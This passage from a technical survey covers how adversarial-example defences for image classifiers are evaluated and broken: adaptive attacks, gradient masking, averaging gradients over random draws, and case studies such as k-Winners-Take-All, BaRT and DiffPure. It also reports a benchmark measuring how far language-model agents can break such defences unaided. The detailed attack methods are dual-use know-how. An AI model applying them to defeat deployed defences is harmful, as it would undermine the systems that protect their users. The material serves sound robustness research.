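| DeiT-S | 65.04 | 27.24 | same |
| DeiT-S with noise | 68.77 | 31.07 | 25.90 |

On ResNet-50, noise appeared to add almost 10 points of robust accuracy, but under the better attack the noisy network was 6 points worse than the plain one. Every version of the noise tested showed the same reversal on both architectures. The noisy networks are also more accurate on unaltered images, so some of the lost robustness may reflect the usual trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy rather than harm from the noise.

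All five signs compare one attack with another, or with itself at a different budget. If every attack has the same weakness, such as relying on a single draw of the noise, the results can be consistent but wrong. Any one sign is therefore good evidence that an evaluation is faulty, but the absence of all five is only weak evidence that it is sound. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding attacks with averaged gradients to the list, but accept that this would not cover every case.

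### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence after every detail of that defence is fixed. The attacker may use any information about the defence, and only the threat model limits the attack.

By 2020, nearly every new paper on defences included an attack that the defence's designers described as adaptive, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen such defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them using existing techniques. In many cases, the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

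One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a layer has two units with values 5.00 and 4.99, $k$ is 1, and the next layer subtracts the second unit from the first, the output is 5.00. If a slight change to the image raises the second unit to 5.01, the output becomes −5.01. The gradient at the original image does not reflect this jump, because the second unit was set to zero there.

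At a budget of 8/255, the designers reported CIFAR-10 accuracies of 13.1 per cent for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and 50.0 per cent for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues doubted these figures because the attacks had run for only 20 to 40 steps without restarts, and because nobody had tried an attack that queries the defended network directly. The paper's only black-box attacks were transfer attacks, which are often weak even when the source network has the same architecture.

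They first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the loss along a random direction from an image and found plateaus separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1 per cent of the pixel range. Because a gradient describes only the slope of the current plateau, it gives no information about the next jump.

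This suggested estimating the slope over a wider region. If $\delta$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value, the average loss around $x$ is a smooth function, and its gradient depends only on values of the loss:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(x+\delta)\right] = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(L(x+\delta)-L(x-\delta)\right)\delta\right]$$

For instance, if the loss is flat except for a jump from 0 to 1 two grey levels away, its ordinary gradient is zero. With $\sigma = 2$, the averaged loss has a slope of about 0.12 per grey level towards the jump. (The formula that Tramèr and colleagues print averages gradients instead of differences in loss. It may be a misprint, since they describe estimating gradients from finite differences, and averaged gradients would miss the jumps.)

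Using 100 steps with 20,000 random perturbations each, the attack reduced accuracy to 0 per cent on the ordinary network and 0.16 per cent on the adversarially trained one. As with thermometer encoding, the added defence had undone the benefit of adversarial training.

The attack evaluates the network about two million times per image, but that isn't evidence that the defence is robust. Athalye and colleagues argue that making the attacker's computation ten times longer does not make a defence more robust.

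An attack can fail even when the gradient is useful, because the attacker is maximising the wrong objective. Another of the thirteen defences rejects an image if adding noise changes its logits in an unusual way, and its designers claimed that it detects 71.4 per cent of adversarial examples. Ordinary attacks are easy to detect because PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident, while Carlini–Wagner stops so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to match the logits of an unaltered image from another class. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17 per cent of these images. When the attack also matched the logits under noise, the detector caught none.

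Other repairs are trivial. One defence computed $\log(\exp(z))$, which equals $z$ in exact arithmetic but makes the gradients numerically unstable. Removing this step was enough to break the defence.

No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break new defences. It counts adversarial training as robust in practice, but notes that such training does not protect against other threat models.

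### Testing the attack itself

An adaptive attack can fail too, and its designer then needs some way to tell whether the defence or the attack is responsible. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack can find it. Their binarisation test works as follows for each test image:

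1. Keep the whole network except its last layer, which turns internal features into logits.
2. Sample many points well inside the budget around the image, and one or more points exactly at its edge.
3. Train a new last layer to put the image and the inner points in class 0 and the edge points in class 1. Skip the image if no such layer separates them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on this two-class network, starting from the image.

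Every edge point is an adversarial example by construction, so a competent attack should find an error. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also try about as many random points as the attack had queries. If random guessing does nearly as well as the attack, the test was too easy to be informative.

Adversarial examples become harder to find as the new boundary moves towards the edge point. Suppose a single feature is at most 3 for the inner points and 5 for the edge point. Boundaries at 3.1 and 4.9 both separate the classes, but the second leaves far fewer adversarial examples. On a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, two weak attacks did worse as the boundary moved towards the edge point, while FAB kept a perfect score. The attacks' results on the real defence matched this pattern, with the weak attacks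 leaving accuracies of 32.32 and 8.16 per cent and FAB leaving 0.71 per cent.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original evaluations of eleven failed. Two of those eleven defences were still unbroken. On one of them, a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack scored 0.04 because the code had mistakenly left the batch normalisation statistics unfrozen, so the network itself changed during the attack. Freezing them and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score and reduced the defence's accuracy from the reported 60.15 per cent to 1 per cent or less.

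The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues, whose original attack ignored it. The test for such defences has two parts, one in which the planted example must escape detection and one in which it must trigger it. An attack that ignores the detector can't reliably pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two parts. A new attack scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99 per cent to less than 12.

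Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved images away from the network's predicted class instead of the true class, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't expose this error because its two-class network labels every original image correctly. The other evaluation was of feature scattering, a defence that is also missed by most of the warning signs. Random guessing succeeded on more than 75 per cent of the planted examples, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

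An attack can fail the test and still break a defence. Four of the improved attacks did so with scores below 0.95, and these low scores suggest that even stronger attacks exist. The test is most useful for checking a paper that reports high robustness, because a low score is enough to reject the evaluation without first building a better attack.

### Can language-model agents break defences?

If adaptive attacks always need expert judgement, breaking defences is also a demanding test for AI systems. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that measures whether language-model agents can do it unaided. They began with 612,495 papers, narrowed these down to 211 varied defences with public code, and managed to run the code for 46 of them. This gave 51 implementations, because some papers propose several defences and some defences have more than one implementation.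 They added 24 real defences from a Google self-study course, rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

The agent gets the paper, the source code, a working forward pass, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within that budget. Computing time and failed attempts are unlimited. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its accuracy on unaltered images.

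General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The team therefore built an agent that works in four stages. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on research code in the March 2025 version of the paper, they recorded how many of the 51 research implementations the agent got through each stage.

| Stage | Implementations completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence as a function from image to class probabilities | 31 |
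| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Extend it to a working PGD attack | 11 |

Many of the agent's failures came from the problems that BPDA addresses. The agent often could not find a differentiable version of a defence's operations, and in one case it wrote a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the pixels. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the right fix. Software problems also caused failures, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow.

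The July 2025 conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) has higher scores. The table combines the two versions and gives the percentage of defences broken.

| Agent | Course exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79 | 30 |
| Ensemble of agents | 87 | 37 |

The gap between the columns is the main finding. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 do almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many defences in research code. Models with similar results on tidy exercises can therefore differ greatly in practical ability.

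The 37 per cent score understates how well the agent did, because even a perfect attack would not break every defence under the success rule. For example, an adversarially trained network with 90 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 60 per cent true robust accuracy would count as unbroken whatever the agent did. The collection includes few defences of this kind, but the highest possible score is still probably below 100 per cent.

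Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models may have seen in training. That seems to have helped little, since success rates barely improved when the team gave the agents the relevant attack paper. The scores are more than a year old and come from models since replaced, so they are a poor guide to what agents can break now. Even so, they already weaken the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, at least for defences with simple code.

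## Attacking a classifier that answers at random

A randomised classifier is a function of two inputs, the image $x$ and a random draw $r$. It computes logits $f(x,r)$ and returns the class with the highest logit, $C_r(x)$. The draw might be a shift of the image, noise added to the pixels, or a choice of which units in the network to switch off. For a fixed $r$, the classifier is an ordinary network with an ordinary gradient. But the attacker must choose the image before the classifier draws $r$.

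### Three meanings of robust accuracy

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) points out that accuracy and error need new definitions for randomised classifiers. Researchers use at least three definitions. Let $p(x') = \Pr_r[C_r(x')=y]$ be the probability that the classifier labels the altered image $x'$ correctly on a fresh random draw $r$.

- Single-draw accuracy is the chance of a right answer to one query. Each test image contributes the lowest $p(x')$ in its permitted set.
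- Averaged accuracy is the share of images for which the average output is right. The classifier computes $F(x') = \mathbb{E}_r[f(x',r)]$ and gives the class with the highest entry, so each image counts as simply right or wrong. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) defines the prediction of a stochastic classifier in this way.
- Repeated-query accuracy is the chance of right answers to all of $N$ queries. With independent draws, it is $p(x')^N$.

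An attacker can exploit a small error rate by submitting the same image repeatedly. If an altered image has a 10 per cent chance of fooling the classifier on each query, the probability that it fails on all of 20 queries is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. The attacker therefore has about an 88 per cent chance of causing at least one error in 20 queries.

The next table applies the three meanings to four altered images.

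| Chance of a right answer per query | Right on a majority of draws? | Chance of 20 right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Yes | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.00004 |
| 0.40 | No | almost 0 |

Robust accuracy on these images is 72 per cent for a single draw, 75 per cent for a majority vote over many draws, and 23 per cent for 20 queries. A majority vote and an average of logits can also give different answers. If the true class's logit leads by 1 in two draws and trails by 5 in a third, the class wins the vote but trails by 1 on average.

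### Averaging gradients over draws

Ordinary PGD gets a different gradient from a random classifier each time it asks for one. Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the loss on one draw with the average loss over all draws:

$$J(x) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f(x,r),\,y)\right]$$

If there are $K$ possible draws with probabilities $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$, this is a weighted sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

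$$\nabla_x J = \nabla_x \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k L(f(x,r_k),y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k \nabla_x L(f(x,r_k),y) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\nabla_x L(f(x,r),y)\right]$$

The same exchange works for continuous noise under mild smoothness conditions. It also needs the probabilities to be the same for every image. If $\pi_k$ depends on $x$, the product rule adds the terms $L(f(x,r_k),y)\,\nabla_x\pi_k$, which the averaged gradient leaves out. One example is stochastic activation pruning, which drops units with probabilities that depend on how strongly the image activates them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this defence in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*.

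If a defence chooses among sixteen shifts, the attacker can compute the average gradient exactly from sixteen gradients. For most defences, the attacker has to estimate it from $m$ draws.

```
PGD with EOT(image x, class y, budget ε, step α, steps T, samples m)

x' ← x + noise, each entry uniform between −ε and ε
x' ← clip x' to [0, 1]
repeat T times:
    G ← 0
    repeat m times:
        r ← fresh draw from the defence's distribution
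        G ← G + gradient of L(f(x', r), y) with respect to x'
    x' ← x' + α · sign(G / m)
    x' ← clip x' to [x − ε, x + ε], then to [0, 1]
return x' and its error rate on many new draws
```

This version of PGD continues after the first wrong answer, unlike the earlier one, because a single wrong answer might be due to chance. The final error rate has to be measured on new random draws because the attack has already adapted the image to the old ones.

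Carlini and colleagues recommend first testing such an attack with the randomness switched off. The evaluator fixes one value of $r$ and attacks the resulting deterministic network. If the attack fails even on this network, the attack is probably at fault. Once it works, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and check that the success rate starts to fall.

### The average loss and the loss of the average

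An attacker can average the losses, as in $J$, or average the outputs and then compute one loss, $L(\mathbb{E}_r[f(x,r)],\,y)$. The two are equal when the loss is linear in the logits, such as the margin between the true class and one fixed rival, but they differ for cross-entropy. Liu and Wei (2025) mention this difference in a footnote in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* and add that Athalye and colleagues did not discuss it explicitly.

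The difference can be large. Suppose there are two classes and two equally likely draws. The true class leads by 6 in one draw and trails by 4 in the other.

| Objective | Value | Weight on the gradient, draw with lead 6 | Weight on the gradient, draw with lead −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the cross-entropies | 2.01 | 0.001 | 0.491 |
| Cross-entropy of the average logits | 0.31 | 0.134 | 0.134 |

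To fool the classifier more often, the attacker has to change the answer in the first draw. The average of the cross-entropies gives that draw about 400 times less weight than the second, where the answer is already wrong. Averaging the logits weights the two draws equally, but the attacker could then push the average lead below zero by reducing the lead further in the second draw, which doesn't raise the error rate.

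The natural choice between averaging the classifier's outputs and averaging its losses over random draws depends on which accuracy the evaluation measures. Averaging the outputs suits an attack on the averaged classifier. Averaging the losses is closer to the goal for single-draw accuracy, and using a margin loss keeps the attack from neglecting draws that the classifier still gets right with confidence.

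### How many draws are enough

Consider one pixel value whose gradient varies between draws with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $m$ independent samples has the same mean and a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. If it is roughly normally distributed, its sign is wrong with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}\sqrt{m}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives this probability for a mean of 0.2 standard deviations.

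| Draws averaged | Chance of the wrong sign (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42 |
| 5 | 33 |
| 20 | 19 |
| 100 | 2 |

A single draw is only slightly better than a coin toss here. If the mean were ten times smaller, the attacker would need a hundred times as many draws for the same reliability.

The formula does not depend on the number of possible draws, so a defence with sixteen shifts and one with $2^{1000}$ patterns of switched-off units are equally hard to sample if their gradients have the same ratio of mean to spread. Carlini and colleagues warn defenders against relying on a large number of possible draws, because an image that fools the classifier on a moderate number of them often fools it on new ones too.

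Wang and colleagues measured how much the gradient varies. Its average standard deviation was 0.03 for stochastic activation pruning, 0.64 for a defence that adds Gaussian noise, and 0.80 for the largest version of their own defence, hierarchical random switching. Their defence divides the network into blocks, trains several versions of each block, and picks one version of each at random whenever an image passes through. Plain PGD, which does no averaging, failed on 29, 40 and 70 per cent of attempts respectively, compared with 29 per cent for the undefended network. Activation pruning therefore gave almost no protection even against this attack. The results fit the sampling-error explanation, but real robustness could also explain them, since more varied networks may share fewer adversarial examples.

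The normal approximation can fail for small samples. Wang and colleagues drew 200 gradients for one randomly chosen input value and found that their distribution had a single peak for pruning, dropout and Gaussian noise, but was less regular for their own defence. Suppose a gradient is −1 in 60 per cent of draws and +2 in the other 40 per cent. The average is +0.2, so the attack should raise the pixel value. A single draw has the wrong sign 60 per cent of the time, but the normal approximation gives 45 per cent. When 20 draws are averaged, the result has the wrong sign 25 per cent of the time, close to the 27 per cent given by the approximation.

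### Dividing the computation between draws and steps

An attack with 100 steps of one draw each and an attack with five steps of 20 draws each both compute 100 gradients, so the total number of gradients is a fairer measure of effort than the number of steps. We can compare ways of dividing that total between steps and draws by returning to the pixel value whose gradient has a mean of 0.2 standard deviations, assuming that the gradient has the same distribution everywhere and that the perturbation budget is 8 grey levels.

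| Draws per step | Step size (levels) | Gradients to reach the edge of the budget | Average distance from the edge afterwards (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 50 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.25 | about 200 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 1 | about 250 | 0.3 |

Taking many small steps achieves much of what averaging the gradient does, because errors in one step tend to cancel with errors in later ones. In a real network, the gradient also changes as the attack alters the image, and more steps let the attacker track those changes.

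However, taking more single-draw steps does not help with the skewed gradient of −1 and +2. PGD takes the sign of each gradient before the steps can average them, so the value drifts downwards for as long as the attack runs. The attacker needs either several draws per step or a momentum term that adds up the gradients before PGD takes the sign. Adding draws can also be faster than adding steps, because a graphics processor can compute draws in parallel, while each step has to wait for the previous one. This saves no time once other images already fill the processor.

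*On the Security of Randomized Defenses* suggests that some applications might safely use randomised classifiers against white-box attackers who must produce adversarial examples in real time. This does not hold for attackers who can prepare images in advance.

### AutoAttack's "rand" mode

Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to randomised defences by averaging 20 gradients at each step of APGD and using untargeted versions of both losses. They left out FAB because it returns images so close to the class boundary that a slight variation in the classifier is likely to undo the error. They also modified Square Attack to keep a change only if it improved the average loss over 20 forward passes, and limited it to 1,000 iterations to save time.

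Croce and Hein's attacks gave lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all nine of their tests on randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven of them. Only three of the nine tests used averaged gradients. The other six tested a family of defences with so little randomness that Croce and Hein attacked one version without averaging and reused the resulting images on the rest.

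The "rand" mode in the released software runs only the two APGD attacks, with 20 draws per step. Each attack takes 100 steps, so an image that survives both requires 4,000 gradients.

The software accepted an image as adversarial after a single wrong answer, according to *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024). This is a poor test when the classifier's answers vary between draws. Suppose an early, weak perturbation fools the classifier on 10 per cent of draws. If the attack checks such images 20 times, it has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong answer and keeping an image that the classifier will usually get right. *Towards Understanding* instead evaluated each image 20 times and kept the one on which the classifier was least accurate. Measured accuracy fell by up to 10 points, to about the same level as under PGD with 20 steps and 10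 draws per step.

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found a similar weakness. Against classifiers that randomly transform the image, AutoAttack did much worse than a baseline EOT attack, and its "rand" mode did worse than its standard mode. The paper gives the same reason, that an attacker should maximise the expected loss rather than stop at an image that the classifier gets wrong once. Conversely, an evaluator can understate single-draw accuracy by counting an image as lost because of one unlucky draw.

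### The case for judging the averaged classifier

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) argue in *Stochastic Security* that a fair evaluation should judge only the averaged classifier $F$. Their defence applies 1,500 small random updates to the image, moving it towards images to which a generative model assigns higher probability. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. Although the updates are random, $F$ is a fixed function of the image, and the defender can approximate it as closely as they like by averaging the logits of enough updated copies.

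They object to the common practice of judging a random classifier on one draw, or on the 10 to 30 draws the attacker uses. In their experiments, many images got different labels from one run to the next with about 10 copies, but the label was consistently right with about 150. An evaluator using 10 copies could therefore attribute to the attack an error that was due to chance.

By the sampling formula, if the true class leads by 0.2 standard deviations on average, an average over 15 copies gives the wrong class 22 per cent of the time, and an average over 150 copies does so 0.7 per cent of the time. With 15 copies, an attack that checks the label at each of 50 steps would almost certainly record at least one error, even if its perturbations had no effect.

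Hill and colleagues' attack therefore first uses 15 copies to compute the gradient and check the label, combining EOT with BPDA to avoid differentiating through the updates. If the label is wrong, the attack checks again with 150 copies and counts a success only if the label is still wrong. Their tests suggest that the attack gains little from using more than 20 to 30 copies, and that most successes come within the first 50 steps. They concede that some later successes may still be due to chance.

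With this method they measured 54.90 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 84.12 per cent accuracy on unaltered images, for a classifier that had no adversarial training. Attacking the full test set once took about two and a half days on four graphics processors.

Their argument is sound for a system that averages 150 copies before it answers. Such a system needs 225,000 updates per image. One that answers from a single copy uses less computation but has a different robust accuracy, which can be much lower. Chance errors also harm users as much as any other errors. Excluding them makes sense when measuring the effect of a perturbation, but not when measuring how often a deployed classifier fails.

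### The case against randomness

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, treat chance errors as a weakness of the defence. They consider an attacker who needs only one misclassification and can submit the same image many times, as might happen where queries require few resources and carry little risk. The attacker needs to see only the label. They call the loss of robustness from repeated queries the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

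They tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to $n$ copies of an image and takes a majority vote. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they classified 100,000 noisy copies, divided the results into groups of $n$, and took a majority vote in each group. For comparison, they made a deterministic version that reuses the same noise for every query. Repeating the query, with no gradient attack, made the random version less accurate with every extra attempt. Its accuracy ended below the deterministic version's, even with the usual 100 copies.

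Lucas and colleagues conclude that a random classifier is always more vulnerable than a deterministic one to a persistent attacker. Their proof compares $p^N$ with the accuracy of a classifier that uses one fixed draw. Averaged over draws, the fixed classifier gets a given image right with probability $p$, which is at least $p^N$. This holds when the image does not depend on the draw, but a white-box attacker knows the fixed draw and can design an image for it.

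In the earlier example, the defence has two equally likely draws whose adversarial examples do not overlap. If the draw is fixed, the attacker succeeds at the first attempt. With fresh draws, the classifier survives $N$ attempts with probability $1/2^N$. If instead one altered image fools 10 per cent of draws and the others have no adversarial examples within the budget, the classifier survives 90 per cent of the time with a fixed draw, but survives 20 attempts only 12 per cent of the time with fresh draws. Fixing the draw therefore protects against repeated attempts but lets an attacker who knows the draw exploit it, so the net effect depends on the defence.

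Lucas and colleagues also ran PGD on random and deterministic versions of three defences. For randomised smoothing, the two versions had the same robust accuracy with about five or more copies. For a defence based on an energy-based model, similar to Hill and colleagues' but with random noise only at the start, the two versions' results were nearly identical. The third defence was DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a generator trained to turn noise into images.

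| Noise patterns DiffPure cycles through | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67 |
| 2 | 83 |
| Fresh noise every time | 88 |

Three patterns were enough to match the accuracy achieved with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues stress that the deterministic version keeps 76 per cent of the original's robustness, and infer that most of that robustness comes from the denoising. But removing the randomness lowered robustness by 21 points, so these results do not support their broader claim that deterministic versions are equally robust. Randomised smoothing also loses its mathematical guarantee, which PGD can't measure, because the guarantee requires fresh noise and no longer holds when the attacker knows the noise in advance.

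The stronger argument is that randomness makes evaluation harder. It hides whether the underlying loss is smooth, and it weakens the black-box attacks that evaluators use to expose masked gradients. A deterministic classifier allows simpler checks, such as the grid sweep that Lucas and colleagues propose. The evaluator picks one to six directions around an image, tests a regular grid of points along them, and runs PGD restricted to the same directions. With six directions and nine values for each, the grid has at most 531,441 points.

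Lucas and colleagues tried the sweep on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that masks gradients with sudden jumps. Within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5, the sweep broke 95 per cent of the images that any of the methods could break, while PGD broke 63 per cent with one run and 91 per cent with 20. On an undefended network, 10 runs of PGD broke every image that any of the methods could. On a random classifier, the evaluator would have to test each grid point many times to estimate its error rate. They recommend that anyone who proposes a randomised defence also test a deterministic version of it.

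### Is EOT only a transfer attack?

Liu and Wei go further and argue that EOT itself is inadequate. The attacker computes gradients for some random draws of the classifier, which then answers with another draw. In their view, this makes EOT a transfer attack, because it optimises an image against the average system and tests it on a single random draw.

Their evidence comes from diffusion-based purification, where randomness has an unusually large effect. Changing the noise caused about 170 times as much variance in the purified image as perturbing the input did. They also measured the correlation between perturbations, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. It averaged 0.08 between perturbations made for two different fixed draws of the noise, and 0.17 between an EOT perturbation and one made for the draw used in the test.

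They then fixed the noise throughout, so that the attack and the test used the same draw. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, under PGD with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and under BPDA with a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Fresh noise, one draw per step | Fresh noise, EOT | Same fixed noise in attack and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.9 | 59.3 | 23.7 |
| ImageNet | 63.7 | 59.0 | 29.5 |

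Liu and Wei call the last column "bona fide" robustness, and attribute the rest to gradient masking caused by randomness. To explain the size of the masking effect, they model the adversarial directions for each draw as a narrow cone. An attack succeeds if it points far enough into the cone for the draw the classifier uses, so a lower correlation means fewer successes. In their experiments, accuracy did fall as the correlation rose, but no attack had a correlation between 0.2 and 1.

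The low correlations show that an image designed for one draw is a poor attack on another, but not that EOT follows the wrong gradient. If the attacker averages the losses, EOT estimates the gradient of the expected loss on a fresh draw, which is the right quantity for an attacker who cannot know the draw. Liu and Wei compare against an attacker who knows the draw, but the white-box threat model excludes that knowledge.

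Even a perfect EOT attack would correlate weakly with their reference. As a rough model, suppose that the best perturbations for different draws have equal lengths and pairwise correlation $\rho$. The average of $m$ of them then has a correlation with the perturbation for a new draw of

$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{m}}{\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}}$$

which approaches $\sqrt{\rho}$ as $m$ grows. With $\rho = 0.08$, the limit is about 0.28, and ten draws give about 0.2. The measured 0.17 is therefore much closer to the best possible value than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

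The fixed-noise accuracy also answers a different question from single-draw accuracy. With perfect attacks,

$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[\min_{x'\in S(x)} \mathbf{1}[C_r(x')=y]\right] \;\le\; \min_{x'\in S(x)} \mathbb{E}_r\left[\mathbf{1}[C_r(x')=y]\right]$$

because the attacker on the left can choose a new image for each draw. In the example of two draws with no adversarial examples in common, the left side is 0 and the right side is one half, although no gradient is masked. Some of the 36-point gap between EOT and fixed noise on CIFAR-10 may be a real benefit of unpredictable noise, and some may be the failure of EOT to find the best image. Liu and Wei's experiments can't separate the two. Running EOT with many more draws and steps would help, since any further fall in accuracy would have to come from the second source.

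Fixing the noise is also the right way to test a defence whose noise an attacker can predict. Liu and Wei's results for this test conflict with those of Lucas and colleagues, who measured 67 per cent accuracy for DiffPure with fixed noise. Lucas and colleagues describe the noise added at the start as DiffPure's only random component, while Liu and Wei fixed the noise in both the adding and the removing stages. The attack by Lucas and colleagues also left the fully random version with 88 per cent accuracy, 16 points more than Liu and Wei's PGD attack did with one draw per step, so it may have been weaker.

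## How randomised defences have fared

Designers of randomised defences have put the randomness in the image, in the layers of the network, and in generative models that clean the image before classification. Many of the best-known defences lost most of their reported accuracy when other researchers attacked them, and some lost all of it. The designers' own results for two recent defences, DRIFT and oscillatory predictive learning, contain signs that the attacks used to test them were too weak.

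### Random resizing, activation pruning and noisy layers

Xie and colleagues resize each image by a random amount and add random padding before the network classifies it. Their defence came second in a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference, but *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* points out that they did not test it against an attacker who knew the transformations. Dhillon and colleagues put the randomness inside the network, using stochastic activation pruning.

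Both groups claimed white-box robustness, so Athalye and colleagues included their defences in the 2018 case study. Using expectation over transformation (EOT) and a perturbation budget of 0.031, they reduced accuracy to zero against the resizing defence on ImageNet and the pruning defence on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet attack was targeted, with the target class chosen at random.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether attacks on randomised defences need to average gradients over several random draws. They repeated published attacks on five defences with one draw per step, otherwise changing only the number and size of the steps. The defences were resizing, pruning, and one each by Guo, Xiao and Roth with their colleagues.

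| Defence | Steps × draws, with averaging | Success (%) | Steps, one draw each | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie (resizing and padding) | 1,000 × 30 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Dhillon (activation pruning) | 500 × 10 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Guo | 1,000 × 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 99.0 |
| Xiao | 100 × 1,000 | 100 | 40,000 | 98.4 |
| Roth | 100 × 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 96.1 |

The simpler attack broke resizing and pruning with no extra steps. The attacks on the other three defences needed smaller steps, and two also needed far more of them. The simpler attack on resizing used 200 gradients per image, compared with 30,000 for the original attack. The kind of attack people already ran on deterministic networks would therefore have exposed these defences, as long as it included the random operation.

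The same was true of a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. On 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 8/255, the attack had a 100 per cent success rate both with ten steps that each averaged five draws and with 50 steps of one draw each, so the extra steps substituted for averaging.

Averaging gradients over several random draws starts to help when the randomness is stronger. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to ImageNet images and ran targeted attacks with 1,000 gradients each. The attack succeeded on 40.3 per cent of images when it took 100 steps and averaged ten draws at each step, and on 34.8 per cent when it took 1,000 steps with one draw at each.

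Popovic and colleagues also tested Parametric Noise Injection on a transformer, DeiT-S, with noise added in its layers. Here too, the noise seemed to help until the attack averaged its gradients. The noisy network then did worse than the version without noise.

### BaRT and the tailored attack

In 2019 Raff and colleagues tried to make the randomness much harder to average over. Their defence, the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), applies a random selection from 25 kinds of image transformation, in random order and with random settings. The transformations include blurring, cropping, colour changes and JPEG compression. They reported 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training on ImageNet.

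Some of these transformations have no useful derivative, so Raff and colleagues attacked BaRT with BPDA, training a small convolutional network to imitate each transformation and differentiating through that network. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner found that the networks imitated the transformations poorly. Each output pixel depends only on input pixels within about 11 pixels of it, so the network can't imitate a crop that moves part of a 224-pixel-wide image much farther than that.

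They built their own version of BaRT because Raff and colleagues could not release the original code or weights. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using 40 steps of PGD with EOT and a budget of 16/255. The table gives the accuracy remaining under attack, in per cent.

| Gradient used by the attacker | All transformations | Differentiable ones only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10 | 87.43 |
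| Imitation networks | 52.32 | 65.28 |
| Identity function | 36.49 | 41.25 |
| Exact where possible, imitation elsewhere | 25.24 | 26.06 |

The attack worked better when it treated the transformations as the identity in computing gradients than when it used trained approximations of them, and it worked best with the exact gradients. An attacker should therefore use BPDA only for operations whose true derivative is missing or useless. Using it for differentiable operations as well made BaRT look more than twice as robust as it was.

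Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defence of this type they could. They used 33 differentiable transformations and tuned their strength and frequency with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next settings to try. Their classifier averages its probabilities over several transformed copies of the image. The next table shows its accuracy under three attacks, with a budget of 16/255 for Imagenette and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

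| Attack | Imagenette (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.04 | 81.12 |
| AutoAttack, ten draws per step | 85.46 | 61.13 |
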